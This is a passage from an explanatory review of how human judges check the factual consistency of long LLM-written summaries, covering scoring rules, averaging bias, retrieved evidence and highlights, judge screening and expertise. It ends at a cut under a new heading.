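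Errors are not independent in practice, and this matters for the book summaries that Kim and colleagues collected. Readers found only four of the 130 summaries completely faithful, or five according to a footnote in the same paper. Of the four, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote two, and GPT-4-Turbo and Mixtral wrote one each. Claude 3 Opus wrote none, although it had by far the highest share of faithful claims. If errors were independent, nearly three of Claude 3 Opus's 24 summaries would have been free of them, and almost certainly none of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Errors may cluster because some books are easier to summarise and some readers are more lenient. With so few faultless summaries, the all-or-nothing rule can't rank these models reliably.

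One advantage of the all-or-nothing rule over the share is that it doesn't depend on the size of the unit. In the pipe example, the share rose from zero to two thirds as the units became smaller, but the sentence fails the all-or-nothing rule however we divide it, if the judge notices the false cause. Shares from studies with different units are therefore not directly comparable.

A share also weights every unit equally. The claim that Iris is the main character of *Divine Rivals* counts as much as a claim about whose side her brother is fighting on, so a model can raise its share by adding safe, obvious statements. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving more weight to important units, such as the patients, treatment and outcome in a medical summary. They add that importance varies between fields and readers, which makes weights hard to standardise.

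The all-or-nothing rule suits someone who will rely on every statement, such as a lawyer using a summary in court. The share of consistent units is more informative for comparing models on long summaries, because it distinguishes a summary with one error from one with ten. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, favour graded scores for testing metrics on long documents, where the choice of rule can change which metric ranks highest. If researchers publish the label for every unit, others can calculate both scores.

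### Averaging bias

A judge who gives a whole summary a single yes-or-no label has to apply the all-or-nothing rule mentally. Zhang, Feng and Zhou suspected that judges often accept mostly correct summaries instead, a tendency they call averaging bias.

To test this, they had five open-weight language models label every sentence in four benchmarks whose texts already had one label each. For each text, they calculated the minimum and the mean of each model's sentence labels. If one of three sentences is unsupported, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. They then measured how strongly each number correlated with the existing labels. If the judges followed the all-or-nothing rule, the existing labels should correlate more strongly with the minimum. If the mean correlates at least as strongly, Zhang, Feng and Zhou conclude that the judges were averaging.

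This reasoning holds only if the models are accurate enough. If a model wrongly rejects one sentence out of ten, the minimum drops from 1 to 0 but the mean only from 1 to 0.9. An inaccurate model can therefore make the mean look better even if the judges were strict. The researchers proved that the test works as long as the model's error rate per sentence stays below a threshold, which depends on the benchmark. Their proof assumes that every sentence has the same chance of being supported and that errors occur independently.

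The error rate had to be below 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN, 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and 50% for DiverSumm and HaluEval. To estimate the models' actual error rates, an annotator labelled all the sentences in 25 texts from each benchmark. Every estimate was below its threshold. Zhang, Feng and Zhou write that the 95% confidence intervals were too, but the intervals they list extend above the threshold for all five models on AggreFact-CNN and for three on AggreFact-Other. The models may therefore not have been accurate enough for the test on those two benchmarks.

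The researchers also reviewed by hand some texts that were labelled faithful even though all five models had rejected at least one sentence. An annotator checked the rejected sentences in up to 25 such texts per benchmark, without seeing the existing label.

| Benchmark | Average sentences | Models for which the mean matched better | Suspicious share of texts labelled faithful | Rejected sentences confirmed as unsupported |
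|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The review shows that some texts labelled faithful contain errors. One news summary said a football team had won consecutive games against Arsenal and West Brom, but the article supported only the win over West Brom. Another included stray text from a web page inviting readers to click for the latest Manchester United news.

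It is less clear that averaging caused these errors. A judge who applies the all-or-nothing rule but notices each error only half the time would accept half of the summaries with one error, a quarter of those with two and an eighth of those with three. This judge's labels would follow the number of errors, much as the mean does, even though the judge never knowingly tolerated any. The test can't distinguish this judge from one who sees the errors and forgives them. A clearer rule would help the judge who forgives errors, but the one who misses them needs smaller units to judge or more time.

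### Where the benchmark labels came from

The evidence for averaging is weakest on DiverSumm, which has the longest summaries. This is surprising, because a judge should find it harder to keep track of every sentence in a longer summary. The minimum matched better than the average for two of the five models. When Zhang, Feng and Zhou replaced the yes-or-no labels with the models' estimated probabilities, the minimum matched better for three.

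A likely reason is that most of DiverSumm's summary labels did not come from a single judgement of the whole summary. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini built the benchmark from earlier studies and converted those studies' different labels into yes or no.

| Part of DiverSumm | Summaries | Average sentences | Basis of the summary label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | 147 | 15.0 | labels for each sentence |
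| arXiv | 146 | 6.3 | labels for each sentence |
| ChemSumm | 90 | 7.2 | chemists' detailed error annotations |
| MultiNews | 90 | 7.3 | rating of the whole summary from 1 to 5 |
| QMSum | 90 | 3.0 | rating of the whole summary from 1 to 5 |

The labels for the GovReport and arXiv parts come from Koh and colleagues. According to Zhong and Litman, a summary in these parts counts as inconsistent if it has at least one inconsistent sentence. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini instead say that a summary counts as faithful if a majority of the judges gave it a perfect score. In both accounts, the all-or-nothing rule was applied by calculation rather than by the judges, so they could not average instead. The two parts supply 293 of the 563 summaries, including the longest ones.

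DiverSumm can't show that judges of long summaries are free of averaging bias. Only its 180 summaries from MultiNews and QMSum clearly have labels based on whole-summary ratings, and their sources average only 669 and 1,139 tokens. More than half of the benchmark's labels are strict by construction, which should have favored the minimum, yet the mean still matched better for three of the five models. The 180 rated summaries might explain this, or the test might find bias where none exists. Separate results for each part would help settle this, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou report only combined results.

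The origin of the labels also weakens the two apparently clear results. HaluEval contains no human judgements of consistency. It treats the reference summaries of news articles as faithful and uses ChatGPT to write false versions of them. Its result shows that the references contain unsupported sentences, but it isn't evidence of how judges form an opinion. AggreFact-Other consists largely of answers to questions and other texts that aren't summaries, and many of its labels began as judgements of single claims. The annotator found 54% of its sampled sentences too fragmentary or unclear to label. In AggreFact-CNN, only 399 of the 1,017 summaries, those from SummEval, have labels based on whole-summary ratings.

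A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. Zhang, Feng and Zhou took 10,270 summary sentences from the datasets TofuEval and MSumBench, where people had labelled each sentence individually. They had a language model split the sentences into claims and the five models label the claims, then compared the minimum and the mean of each sentence's claim labels with the human label. The mean matched better in all ten comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.16. However, the researchers didn't measure how often the models mislabelled claims, so false alarms may again have put the minimum at a disadvantage.

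They also inspected 20 sentences that people had labelled faithful although all five models had rejected a claim. Nine contained a real error. One gave a resolution's number as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another described a vote as unanimous when the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". A third turned a collection rate of 40% into an increase of 40%. In the first two, the rest of the sentence was accurate, so a judge giving one label to the whole sentence could easily miss the wrong detail.

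## How much of the source the judge reads

After dividing a summary, researchers have to decide how much of the source to show the judge. For long documents, they do this in four ways. The simplest is to give judges the whole source and let them search it. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians checked statements from summaries of hospital stays against all the available notes in each patient's record. Krishna and colleagues also gave judges the whole source, but highlighted likely evidence. Bishop and colleagues showed only passages that a program had retrieved, and Kim and colleagues hired people who had already read the source.

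| Arrangement | Example | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole source | Chung and colleagues | evidence can come from anywhere | long searches, overlooked evidence |
| Whole source with highlights | Krishna and colleagues | a quicker start | judges may trust the highlights too much |
| Retrieved passages only | Bishop and colleagues | very little reading | the evidence may lie elsewhere |
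| Judges who have already read the source | Kim and colleagues | knowledge of the whole text | judges may misremember |

### Why a statement is harder to reject than to accept

As in the first county audit example, a judge can accept a statement after finding one passage that supports it, but has to search the whole source to reject it, because the evidence could be in any part the judge hasn't read yet.

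The clinicians' labels fit this pattern. They agreed with one another 88.5% of the time on claims from model-written summaries, but only 34.0% of the time on claims that at least one clinician had labelled "Not Supported". Part of the gap comes from how this second group is selected, because it includes every claim that two clinicians accepted and one rejected. Only one of the three pairs of clinicians agrees on such a claim, which gives 33%. But if the clinicians had usually rejected the same claims, the figure would have been well above a third.

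It is also risky to accept a statement based on one passage, because another passage may correct it. Suppose that, according to page 30 of the county water audit, the county will replace its last 19 lead pipes by 2025, but according to page 84, the council has since withdrawn the money. A judge who stops at page 30 would accept a summary's claim that the county will replace the pipes.

A judge who searches the whole source may still lack information the writer had. Chung and colleagues also tested summaries that the patients' own doctors had written. Those doctors could draw on notes from other hospital units and on bedside conversations, neither of which are in the dataset. A clinician could therefore search the whole record and correctly label a true statement as unsupported by it.

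### Highlighting passages in the full source

Highlights in the source are meant to shorten the judge's search for supporting sentences. To choose a highlighting method, Krishna and colleagues took 125 clause-like units from human-written summaries of science-fiction stories and marked the story sentences that best supported each one. They then tested how often each of eight methods ranked the right sentence among its top results.

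| Method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPAL | 61% | 68% | 77% |
| MultiVerS | 47% | 58% | 71% |
| BM25 | 38% | 46% | 56% |
| SIM | 37% | 52% | 60% |
| ROUGE-1 | 31% | 34% | 46% |
| BERTScore | 30% | 37% | 46% |
| DPR | 29% | 31% | 41% |
| SummaC-NLI | 22% | 26% | 34% |

SuperPAL, a program trained to link statements in a summary to statements in its source, performed best, but 39% of the time its top three matches did not include the right sentence. The researchers discarded its weakest matches and highlighted at most five sentences per unit.

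To test whether highlights help judges, researchers altered 50 units from human-written summaries by swapping a name or negating a statement, then adjusted the surrounding text so that no summary contradicted itself. Judges labelled these units and 50 unaltered ones. They worked with no highlights, with SuperPAL's highlights, or with highlights the researchers had chosen by hand. No judge saw more than one version of the same summary.

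| Highlights | Accuracy | Median time per unit | Median time, first five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41.4 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| SuperPAL | 92% | 48.2 seconds | 84.6 seconds |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 40.4 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

Highlights did not make the judges more accurate. They saved time on the first few units but not overall. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to learning, because a judge who has labelled several units from the same summary knows the story and where to look. Highlights may therefore be more useful when judges label only a few units per source.

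The altered units should have been easy to judge with highlights. If a summary gives the wrong name, a good highlight shows the judge the story sentence with the right one. When a model invents a statement, the story may have no sentence that contradicts it. The published accuracy also combines altered and unaltered units, so it doesn't show whether highlights led judges to miss more errors but wrongly reject fewer correct statements.

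Five freelancers who had used highlights to label model-written summaries answered a questionnaire about the highlights. Four said the highlights were sometimes useful, and the fifth said they were useful, without qualification. Three said the highlights were not enough without reading the whole document, while the other two thought they were sometimes enough for the stories. One freelancer had tried skimming but found it "easier to read the entire document first".

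The freelancers complained that the highlights left out characters' names and mixed up similar objects from different parts of the text. In the biomedical papers, numbers, abbreviations and passages about other researchers' results caused trouble. One freelancer wrote that in summaries with many errors, "the hints were often a mess". The highlights thus helped least with unsupported statements. Krishna and colleagues recommend telling judges to read the entire source and not to rely on highlights alone.

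### Showing only retrieved passages

Bishop and colleagues went further and showed judges only snippets of the source. For their dataset, LongSciVerify, they randomly drew 15 articles from PubMed and 15 from arXiv, and had each one summarised by three systems that could take in a whole article. They sampled three sentences from each of the 90 summaries and used a program to retrieve two snippets from the article for each sentence, each snippet one to three sentences long. For each collection, three judges labelled the same sentences without knowing which system had written them.

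The program turned every sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its meaning. It then compared the summary sentence with each source sentence by cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The numerator is their dot product, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. Sentences with similar meanings should score close to 1.

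The judges had to decide whether each summary sentence followed from its snippets and reject it if it contained any inconsistency. For each decision, a judge saw two snippets totaling at most six sentences, or about 5% of an average PubMed article (124 sentences) and 2% of an average arXiv article (249 sentences).

Suppose that this program has to find evidence in the county audit for the sentence "Complaints about discoloured water fell by a third between 2019 and 2023." It might rank the passages like this:

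| Rank | Page | Passage | Shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | Complaints about discoloured water fell by a third over the same period. We did not examine the cause. | yes |
| 2 | 70 | Residents report discoloured water by telephone. The county logs every complaint. | yes |
| 15 | 12 | The county replaced 41 of its 60 lead supply pipes between 2019 and 2023. | no |

The judge finds the fall in complaints on page 71 but no dates, so the correct label under the rules is "not entailed". A judge with the whole report could trace "the same period" back to page 12 and accept the sentence. The program ranks page 12 low because that passage is about pipes, not complaints.

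Such misses can distort the results. Suppose the source supports 90 out of 100 sentences, the program finds the evidence for 80% of those 90, and the judge makes no mistakes of its own. The judge accepts 72 sentences and rejects 28, including 18 that the source supports. The measured error rate is 28% instead of 10%, and almost two thirds of the rejections are wrong. Retrieval probably works better than this on summaries that copy much of their wording. Relabelling the rejected sentences against the full articles would show how often it failed in LongSciVerify.

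Snippets can also make a sentence look better supported than it is. In one published example, the source was a study of *fimH*, a gene linked to virulence, in *E. coli* bacteria from patients with urinary tract infections. According to one sentence in the summary, the gene was detected in 98% of the bacterial samples. The judge accepted this sentence after reading two snippets, both about earlier studies, one of which had found the gene in 98% of its samples. But anyone reading the summary would take 98% to be the new study's own result, which the judge couldn't check from the snippets.

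LongSciVerify's labels therefore measure whether the two passages most similar to a sentence support it, which is often but not always the same as whether the article does. This could favour metrics that also rely on retrieved passages. Bishop and colleagues' proposed metric compares each summary sentence with the three most similar snippets, chosen by the same kind of search. They compared metrics' scores with the judges' using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores rank the summaries identically and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Their metric reached 0.61 on LongSciVerify's PubMed summaries, but only 0.29 on the PubMed summaries from Krishna and colleagues, whose judges had the full articles. However, BARTScore, which doesn't use retrieval, also dropped, from 0.39 to 0.22, so differences between the summaries or the judges must account for some of the decline.

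The same problem arises when judges receive whole documents but too few of them. For *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of how to trace errors in generated text, judges checked claims against nine or ten articles per question. The researchers replaced some labels with one author's own, sometimes because the evidence was outside those articles or the judges had missed it.

A mixed arrangement would avoid many of these errors. Judges could accept a sentence if the retrieved passages clearly support it, but would have to search the full source before rejecting it. In the example with 100 sentences, they would have to do this search for 28 sentences. Researchers would also need to check a sample of the accepted sentences against the full source, in case other passages contradict them.

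### Hiring people who have already read the book

Retrieval is hardest to rely on for novels, where the evidence for one claim may be spread over many chapters, and reading a whole novel takes a judge many hours. Kim and colleagues solved this by choosing books their judges had already read. Through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, they recruited 14 native English speakers who reported having read at least one English-language book published in 2023 or 2024. They then bought electronic copies of 26 books that these readers listed, and paid the readers $200 per book for the labelling.

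They wanted recent books because a model's training data may include the plots or summaries of older ones. But two of the 26, *Sorrow and Bliss* (2020) and *Flawless* (2022), are older.

The instructions required judges to have "closely read the entire book" beforehand, and the researchers did not expect them to reread it. The screen showed the claims on the left and the full text on the right, which judges could scroll through or search by keyword. Clicking a claim opened a window for the label, explanation and quotations. Each judge worked through all five summaries of a book in random order and commented on the overall quality of each.

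This arrangement depends on the reader's memory. Readers can search the text, but someone who confidently misremembers a scene has little reason to do so. Asking for quotations helps by sending readers back to the text, but it helps least when they reject a claim because nothing in the book supports it.

Kim and colleagues checked whether readers were consistent by comparing the first and last summaries the readers had labelled for five of the books. Forty-six claims in the first summaries had an equivalent in the last, and the readers had given both versions of each claim the same label. This is good evidence against careless labelling, but a reader who misremembered the book would also give the same answer twice.

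The labels are also hard for anyone else to verify. The quotations often refer to characters only by pronouns, and someone who hasn't read the book usually can't judge the claim from the quotations. The quotations covered every part of the reader's explanation for only 51.6% of rejected claims. For 24 of the 26 books, a single reader's interpretation determined every label. The researchers found a second reader for only two books, because few freelancers had read the same ones.

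Letting readers choose the books also limits the kinds of text in the dataset. Twelve of the 26 books are at least partly romances, and only *The Wager*, a history of a shipwreck, is nonfiction. Few people read audit reports or court files for pleasure. Researchers could hire people who have read them for work, but an auditor or lawyer who worked on the case may have a stake in how the summary presents it.

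### Whether the evidence on screen biases judges

Newer interfaces show judges passages, highlights or a model's opinion. Most tests of how this affects judges use short texts and members of the public. These tests can show how displayed evidence might influence judges, but not how large the effect would be for experts reading long reports.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that a model had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. They arranged for about 30% of the answers to be wrong. One group had the full article, another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw only a model's explanation. The times below are averages for decisions that participants got right. The other two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly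 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Material shown | Time per answer | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 9% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 16% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 2% | 60% |

People who saw only three paragraphs rejected more correct answers than people who saw the full article. Irons and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants tended to reject an answer if the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it. The effect was stronger for answers that combined several facts, such as lists of threats to an animal, than for single facts such as a location.

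The explanations had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes argued against the wrong ones. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A more balanced explanation might do less harm, but a judge who accepts 60% of the errors is of little use for measuring them.

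The effect of highlights may also depend on what they mark. In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 30 people read answers next to their source documents and decide whether to include each sentence as written. For 20 of the 35 sentences, the documents contained both support and a contradiction, so participants were supposed to leave those sentences out. They did so 27.9% of the time with no highlights and 23.4% with only the supporting sentences highlighted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the contradicting sentences were highlighted too, the figure rose to 51.9%.

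These highlights came from human annotators, so they were more reliable than a program's would be. Participants included nearly half of the contradicted sentences even when the contradiction was marked in red. Some may have noticed the conflict and considered the supporting passage more convincing. The experiment suggests that highlighting only the support has little effect on how many errors people catch. If so, researchers who want highlights to help with errors also need to mark passages that conflict with the statement.

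Results from other tests are mixed on whether evidence makes people too trusting. *HoT* (2025) reports that highlights in answers to short arithmetic and reading questions made people about 15 seconds faster. With highlights, people recognised 84% of correct answers, up from 79% without them, but caught fewer of the wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with wrong answers less often when the answers came with sources, though they still agreed with 68% of them. Perhaps a link prompts people to look something up, while a highlight makes them feel that someone has already checked.

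The long documents in *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) included government reports, biomedical papers and science-fiction stories, the longest with 10,462 words. For each summary sentence, the interface highlighted the 30% of source sentences most similar to it, or roughly 2,300 words in a government report of average length. Judges also saw whether a model considered the summary sentence correct, and why.

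Lee and colleagues replaced 20% of the tasks with ones whose answers they had set in advance, to catch judges who simply endorsed the model's verdict. This identifies people who always agree with the model, but not careful judges who defer to it only when a sentence is hard to check. Showing every judge the same verdict could also make them agree more often without making them more accurate.

*ReFEree* (2026) compared such assisted labels with independent ones. People labelled summaries of computer code after seeing model-suggested scores, which they could override. These labels correlated at 0.94 with labels made from scratch. This is reassuring, but the correlation would remain high even if the suggestions made every judge slightly more lenient, and a piece of code is much quicker to search than a long report. A stronger test would plant known errors in summaries of long reports, randomly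 decide which judges see a model's verdict, and count missed errors separately from wrongly rejected statements.

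## Who counts as an expert judge

Researchers often call their judges experts, but the word can refer to people with knowledge of the field, skill in close reading, experience with the labelling task, or familiarity with the document being summarized.

Four kinds of expertise could help someone judge a summary of a county water audit. A water engineer knows the field and its technical terms. An editor or teacher may know nothing about pipes but is used to noticing when a sentence claims slightly more than its source supports. A researcher who has labelled hundreds of summaries knows the labelling rules and where models tend to make mistakes. One of the auditors already knows what the report contains and on which page. A person with one kind of expertise may lack the others. An engineer, for example, may never have compared a summary with its source line by line.

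Krishna and colleagues hired six freelancers to judge summaries of science-fiction stories, most of whom had a background in writing, editing or teaching. For summaries of biomedical papers, they rehired three of the six, who said they had experience reading such articles. In *LongNovel* (2026), a test set for finding errors in summaries of novels, 16 specialists in Chinese language and literature wrote and revised the summaries, and two researchers in natural language processing then labelled the errors.

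| Study | Source | Judges | Main kind of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop and colleagues | biomedical papers | clinicians and final-year clinical students | field |
| Bishop and colleagues | other scientific papers | graduates in physical sciences | field |
| Chung and colleagues | patient records | clinicians | field |
| Adams and colleagues | chemistry papers | chemists | field |
| Krishna and colleagues | science-fiction stories | writers, editors and teachers | close reading |
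| Krishna and colleagues | biomedical papers | three of the same freelancers | close reading, some knowledge of the field |
| Subbiah and colleagues | short stories | screened freelancers, then the researchers themselves | close reading, then task experience |
| *LongNovel* | novels | language-processing researchers | task experience |
| Kim and colleagues | recent books | people who had read the book | familiarity with the source |

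### Crowd workers, freelancers and researchers

Doubts about untrained judges go back to early experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, had Turk workers score news summaries from eight systems that experts had already scored. One system copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. The experts ranked it sixth for overall quality, but the workers ranked it first, perhaps because it read smoothly. Differences between workers explained 44% of the variation in their scores, while differences between systems explained only 5%. For the experts, the figures were 28% and 13%.

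The workers rated general quality and saw two reference summaries instead of the source articles, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual consistency. The experts weren't very consistent in their scoring either. They gave identical summaries the same score in only 53% of 226 pairs.

In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) had 350 Mechanical Turk workers judge the factual consistency of four systems' summaries of news articles. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. When workers rated summaries from 1 to 5, alpha was only 0.04 for CNN/DM articles and 0.22 for XSum articles. Forty-three workers repeated their ratings a week later, and their scores changed by an average of 0.92 points.

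Averaging removed much of this noise. Tang and colleagues split the ratings into two halves and compared the systems' scores between them, which correlated at 0.93 on XSum but only 0.46 on CNN/DM. When workers instead picked the most and least consistent of four summaries, the correlation was about 0.9 on both datasets. Crowd workers can therefore rank systems repeatably even when they disagree about individual summaries. But the researchers had no expert labels for comparison, so a repeatable ranking could still be wrong. Testing whether a metric finds particular errors also requires reliable labels for individual statements, and averaging over many summaries doesn't provide them.

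Krishna and colleagues compared crowd workers from Mechanical Turk with freelancers hired through Upwork, using questions that had known answers. Both groups judged highlighted clauses in summaries of science-fiction stories, and the researchers had altered some of the clauses to make them false. The Turk workers all held the site's "Master's" qualification and had approval ratings of at least 90%. They labelled 62% of the clauses correctly, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.15 (another measure of agreement, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when judges always agree). The freelancers, who had professional writing experience, labelled 90% correctly, with a kappa of 0.71.

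The gap between 62% and 90% is wider than it looks, because half of the clauses were false and guessing would give 50%. A judge who knew the answer for 24% of the clauses and guessed the rest would score 62%, but would have to know 80% of the answers to score 90%. Krishna and colleagues don't specify whether the 90% covers all nine freelancers they tested or only the six they hired, who had to score at least 85%.

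Subbiah and colleagues compared the same two websites using real errors. Four workers from each site labelled all 96 summaries of short stories, and a summary counted as consistent if at least three of the four accepted it. By this rule, the Turk workers accepted 97% of the summaries and the Upwork workers 64%. Three of the researchers then labelled the summaries themselves and resolved every disagreement by discussion. They reported finding 45% of the summaries consistent.

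That last figure appears to be a mistake. The results tables in the same paper give 55%, which matches the underlying counts. The researchers rejected 24 summaries that their hired judges also rejected and 19 that those judges had accepted, so they rejected 43 of 96 (45%) and accepted the other 55%. With 55%, the three groups stay in the same order, but the gap between freelancers and researchers shrinks from 19 percentage points to nine.

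A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, since a judge who rejected everything would have the lowest rate. But the Turk workers' rate was clearly too high. After combining several rounds of labelling, Subbiah and colleagues counted errors in 60 of the 96 summaries. The Turk workers had rejected only about three, so they missed at least 57. The researchers' advantage over the freelancers is harder to measure, because the researchers compiled the final labels and counted every error they had found as real. The researchers also discussed their answers, while the freelancers worked alone.

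Neither comparison isolates reading skill. Krishna and colleagues interviewed their freelancers, for example, and people who sell professional services under their own names may have more reason to be careful. Turk workers also change as a group, and Subbiah and colleagues cite research from 2023 that found a steep decline in the quality of the workers' answers over the previous decade. Both comparisons support avoiding unscreened Turk workers for this task, but they don't show that a judge needs a background in writing.

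### How a screening task works

A screening task tests applicants on statements whose correct labels the researchers already know. Krishna and colleagues made theirs from human-written summaries. They altered half of the clauses by swapping names or negating statements, the same kinds of error they used in their test of highlights, and checked by hand that the story no longer supported the altered clauses. Applicants labelled each clause as supported or not, and the researchers hired those who got at least 85% right.

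Such a test excludes people who guess. With 20 clauses and a pass mark of 17, a guesser would pass about once in 780 attempts. The test is worse at separating adequate judges from excellent ones, because someone who labels 80% of such clauses correctly in the long run would pass about 41% of the time.

Artificial errors also tend to be easier to find than real ones. In the audit example, swapping a name might produce "The state replaced 41 of its 60 lead supply pipes." An applicant can search for "41", find the sentence on page 12 and see that the county replaced them. A keyword search is not enough to catch the error in "The new pipes caused the improvement", because both facts are in the report and only the causal link is missing. Applicants who rely on keyword searches could pass the test and then miss such errors in the real work.

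The proportion of errors also differs. Half of the clauses in the test were false, so applicants had good reason to be suspicious, but readers in Kim and colleagues' study rejected only 2.1% of the claims from Claude 3 Opus outright. A judge who has just accepted 40 claims in a row may check the next one less carefully, and a short test can't detect this.

Subbiah and colleagues used an even simpler test, based on the story of the dead narrator. Applicants had to label all four sentences of a summary correctly, including the false one about the friend's promotion. The three people hired for the main work caught plain factual errors, such as a traveller receiving 15 silver coins instead of three for a gold one, but they missed the subtler error about the terrier "named Tomorrow".

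Stricter screening does not solve the problem if it selects for the wrong thing. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) began with 200 Mechanical Turk workers who already had approval ratings of at least 99%. The workers studied definitions and examples, then judged three summaries on six criteria, including whether the article supported all the information in the summary. Sixty-two workers failed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Only 26 passed it and made at most one mistake. These 26 could then rate 40 more summaries for how well they captured the important points, and 12 finished.

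On the second task, the two workers who agreed most reached a kappa of 0.55, while three researchers reached only 0.27. But the workers agreed with experts on correctness less than Zhang and colleagues had hoped. The long second task had tested the workers' stamina and sense of what is important, but not their ability to find unsupported statements. Activity logs also showed that one of the 12 workers had usually submitted ratings in less time than most people would need to read the article.

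Unsuitable judges sometimes mark correct information as wrong. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 crowd workers to mark errors in one-sentence advertisements that a model had written from hotel descriptions. Only 24% passed the attention checks, which included an advertisement promising views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Specialists at the travel company Trivago then checked 60 of the marked passages and found that 32 contained no error. The problem was worse for longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as wrong when they couldn't find it quickly, although the instructions encouraged them to use a keyword search.

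The Turk workers who judged short stories had the opposite fault of accepting summaries that contained errors, perhaps because accepting a whole summary takes less effort than explaining what is wrong with it. Workers who are asked to mark errors, by contrast, may expect to find some. A screening task should therefore count missed errors and false alarms separately. Two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, also passed the hotel attention check, so a check this simple would not expose a worker who used a chatbot to do the task.

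Researchers could make screening more realistic by mixing real model errors, including false links and misread characters, with many correct statements. But applicants may then have good reasons to dispute the official answer. If applicants also explain their labels, researchers can tell a reasonable disagreement from a failure to read the source.

### When a judge needs to know the field

In the survey by Krishna and colleagues, 13 papers stated that long summaries need expert judges, especially in technical fields such as biomedicine. Of the 44 papers in which people judged long summaries, 13 used graduate students or researchers, nine used Mechanical Turk workers, and 11 gave no details about the judges.

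A judge needs some technical knowledge just to recognise that two passages mean the same thing. Suppose the summary of the water audit mentions "lead service lines". An engineer knows that service lines are what the report calls the pipes that connect buildings to the water main, and accepts the statement. An editor who searches the report for "service lines" finds nothing and may reject a correct statement.

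It is less clear how closely a judge's knowledge must match the document. Bishop et al. recruited colleagues as unpaid volunteers, with three clinicians and clinical students judging the biomedical papers and three science graduates judging the arXiv papers. On individual sentences, the biomedical judges reached an alpha of 0.76 and the arXiv judges 0.54. As a possible reason for the difference, they suggest that the arXiv papers were noisy and highly specialised. A degree in a physical science covers only a small part of what physicists and mathematicians write about, so some of the arXiv judges may have been reading papers outside their field.

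The clinicians agreed with each other more than did the freelancers who judged biomedical summaries for Krishna and colleagues, but medical training may not be the reason. For scores averaged over a whole summary, the clinicians' alpha was 0.82 and the freelancers' was 0.61. All the clinicians read the same two short excerpts for each sentence, while the freelancers had whole articles to search. The summaries also came from partly different systems. To measure the effect of medical training, researchers would have to give both groups the same summaries and material.

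In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) compared groups of annotators within a single project, though on chatbots' answers to medical questions instead of summaries. They collected 541 answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, including 140 from a chatbot they had instructed to insert an error. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers first rated each answer as a whole, then checked each section, usually a paragraph or a list item. GPT-5 also checked the sections.

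Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed, to two more sets of reviewers. The 21 general practitioners answered from what they already knew, while the 156 fact-checkers had to search for evidence. Both sets saw the comments of the earlier reviewers and GPT-5 before making a final decision. The table shows the share of confirmed errors that each group had found in the first round.

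| First-round group | People | Found, according to practitioners | Found, according to fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 6 | 37% | 35% |
| Students in medical training | 6 | 22% | 23% |
| Medical professionals | 8 | 12% | 11% |

The people with the most medical training found the fewest errors. They were also wrong more often when they reported one. The practitioners confirmed 80% of the errors that the medical professionals reported and 90% of those that the AI researchers reported.

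Cecil and Freedman did not design the study to compare the groups, and each group saw a different, non-random selection of sections. More importantly, the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for every answer, while the medical professionals could rely on memory. The result may therefore show the value of looking things up more than any disadvantage of medical training. In 12% of their initial judgements, the medical professionals said they could not decide without further research.

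The low figures for all three groups are partly due to a change in the rules. The first-round reviewers did not have to check references, but the practitioners' instructions listed incorrect or non-existent publications among minor errors. About a fifth of the sections in which the practitioners confirmed an error had a comment about a citation. Comments could also sway the final decision, and in 8% of all judgements a practitioner changed from "no error" to "error" after reading them. The practitioners and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of sections, so neither group's judgements are certain to be correct.

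The study also differs from summary checking because its reviewers had to decide whether statements were medically true, which directly requires knowledge of medicine. Someone judging a summary has the source at hand and needs medical knowledge mainly to understand it. If professionals missed so many errors even when they could answer from memory, a medical degree is a poor substitute for checking each statement against the document.

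### Support that only an expert sees

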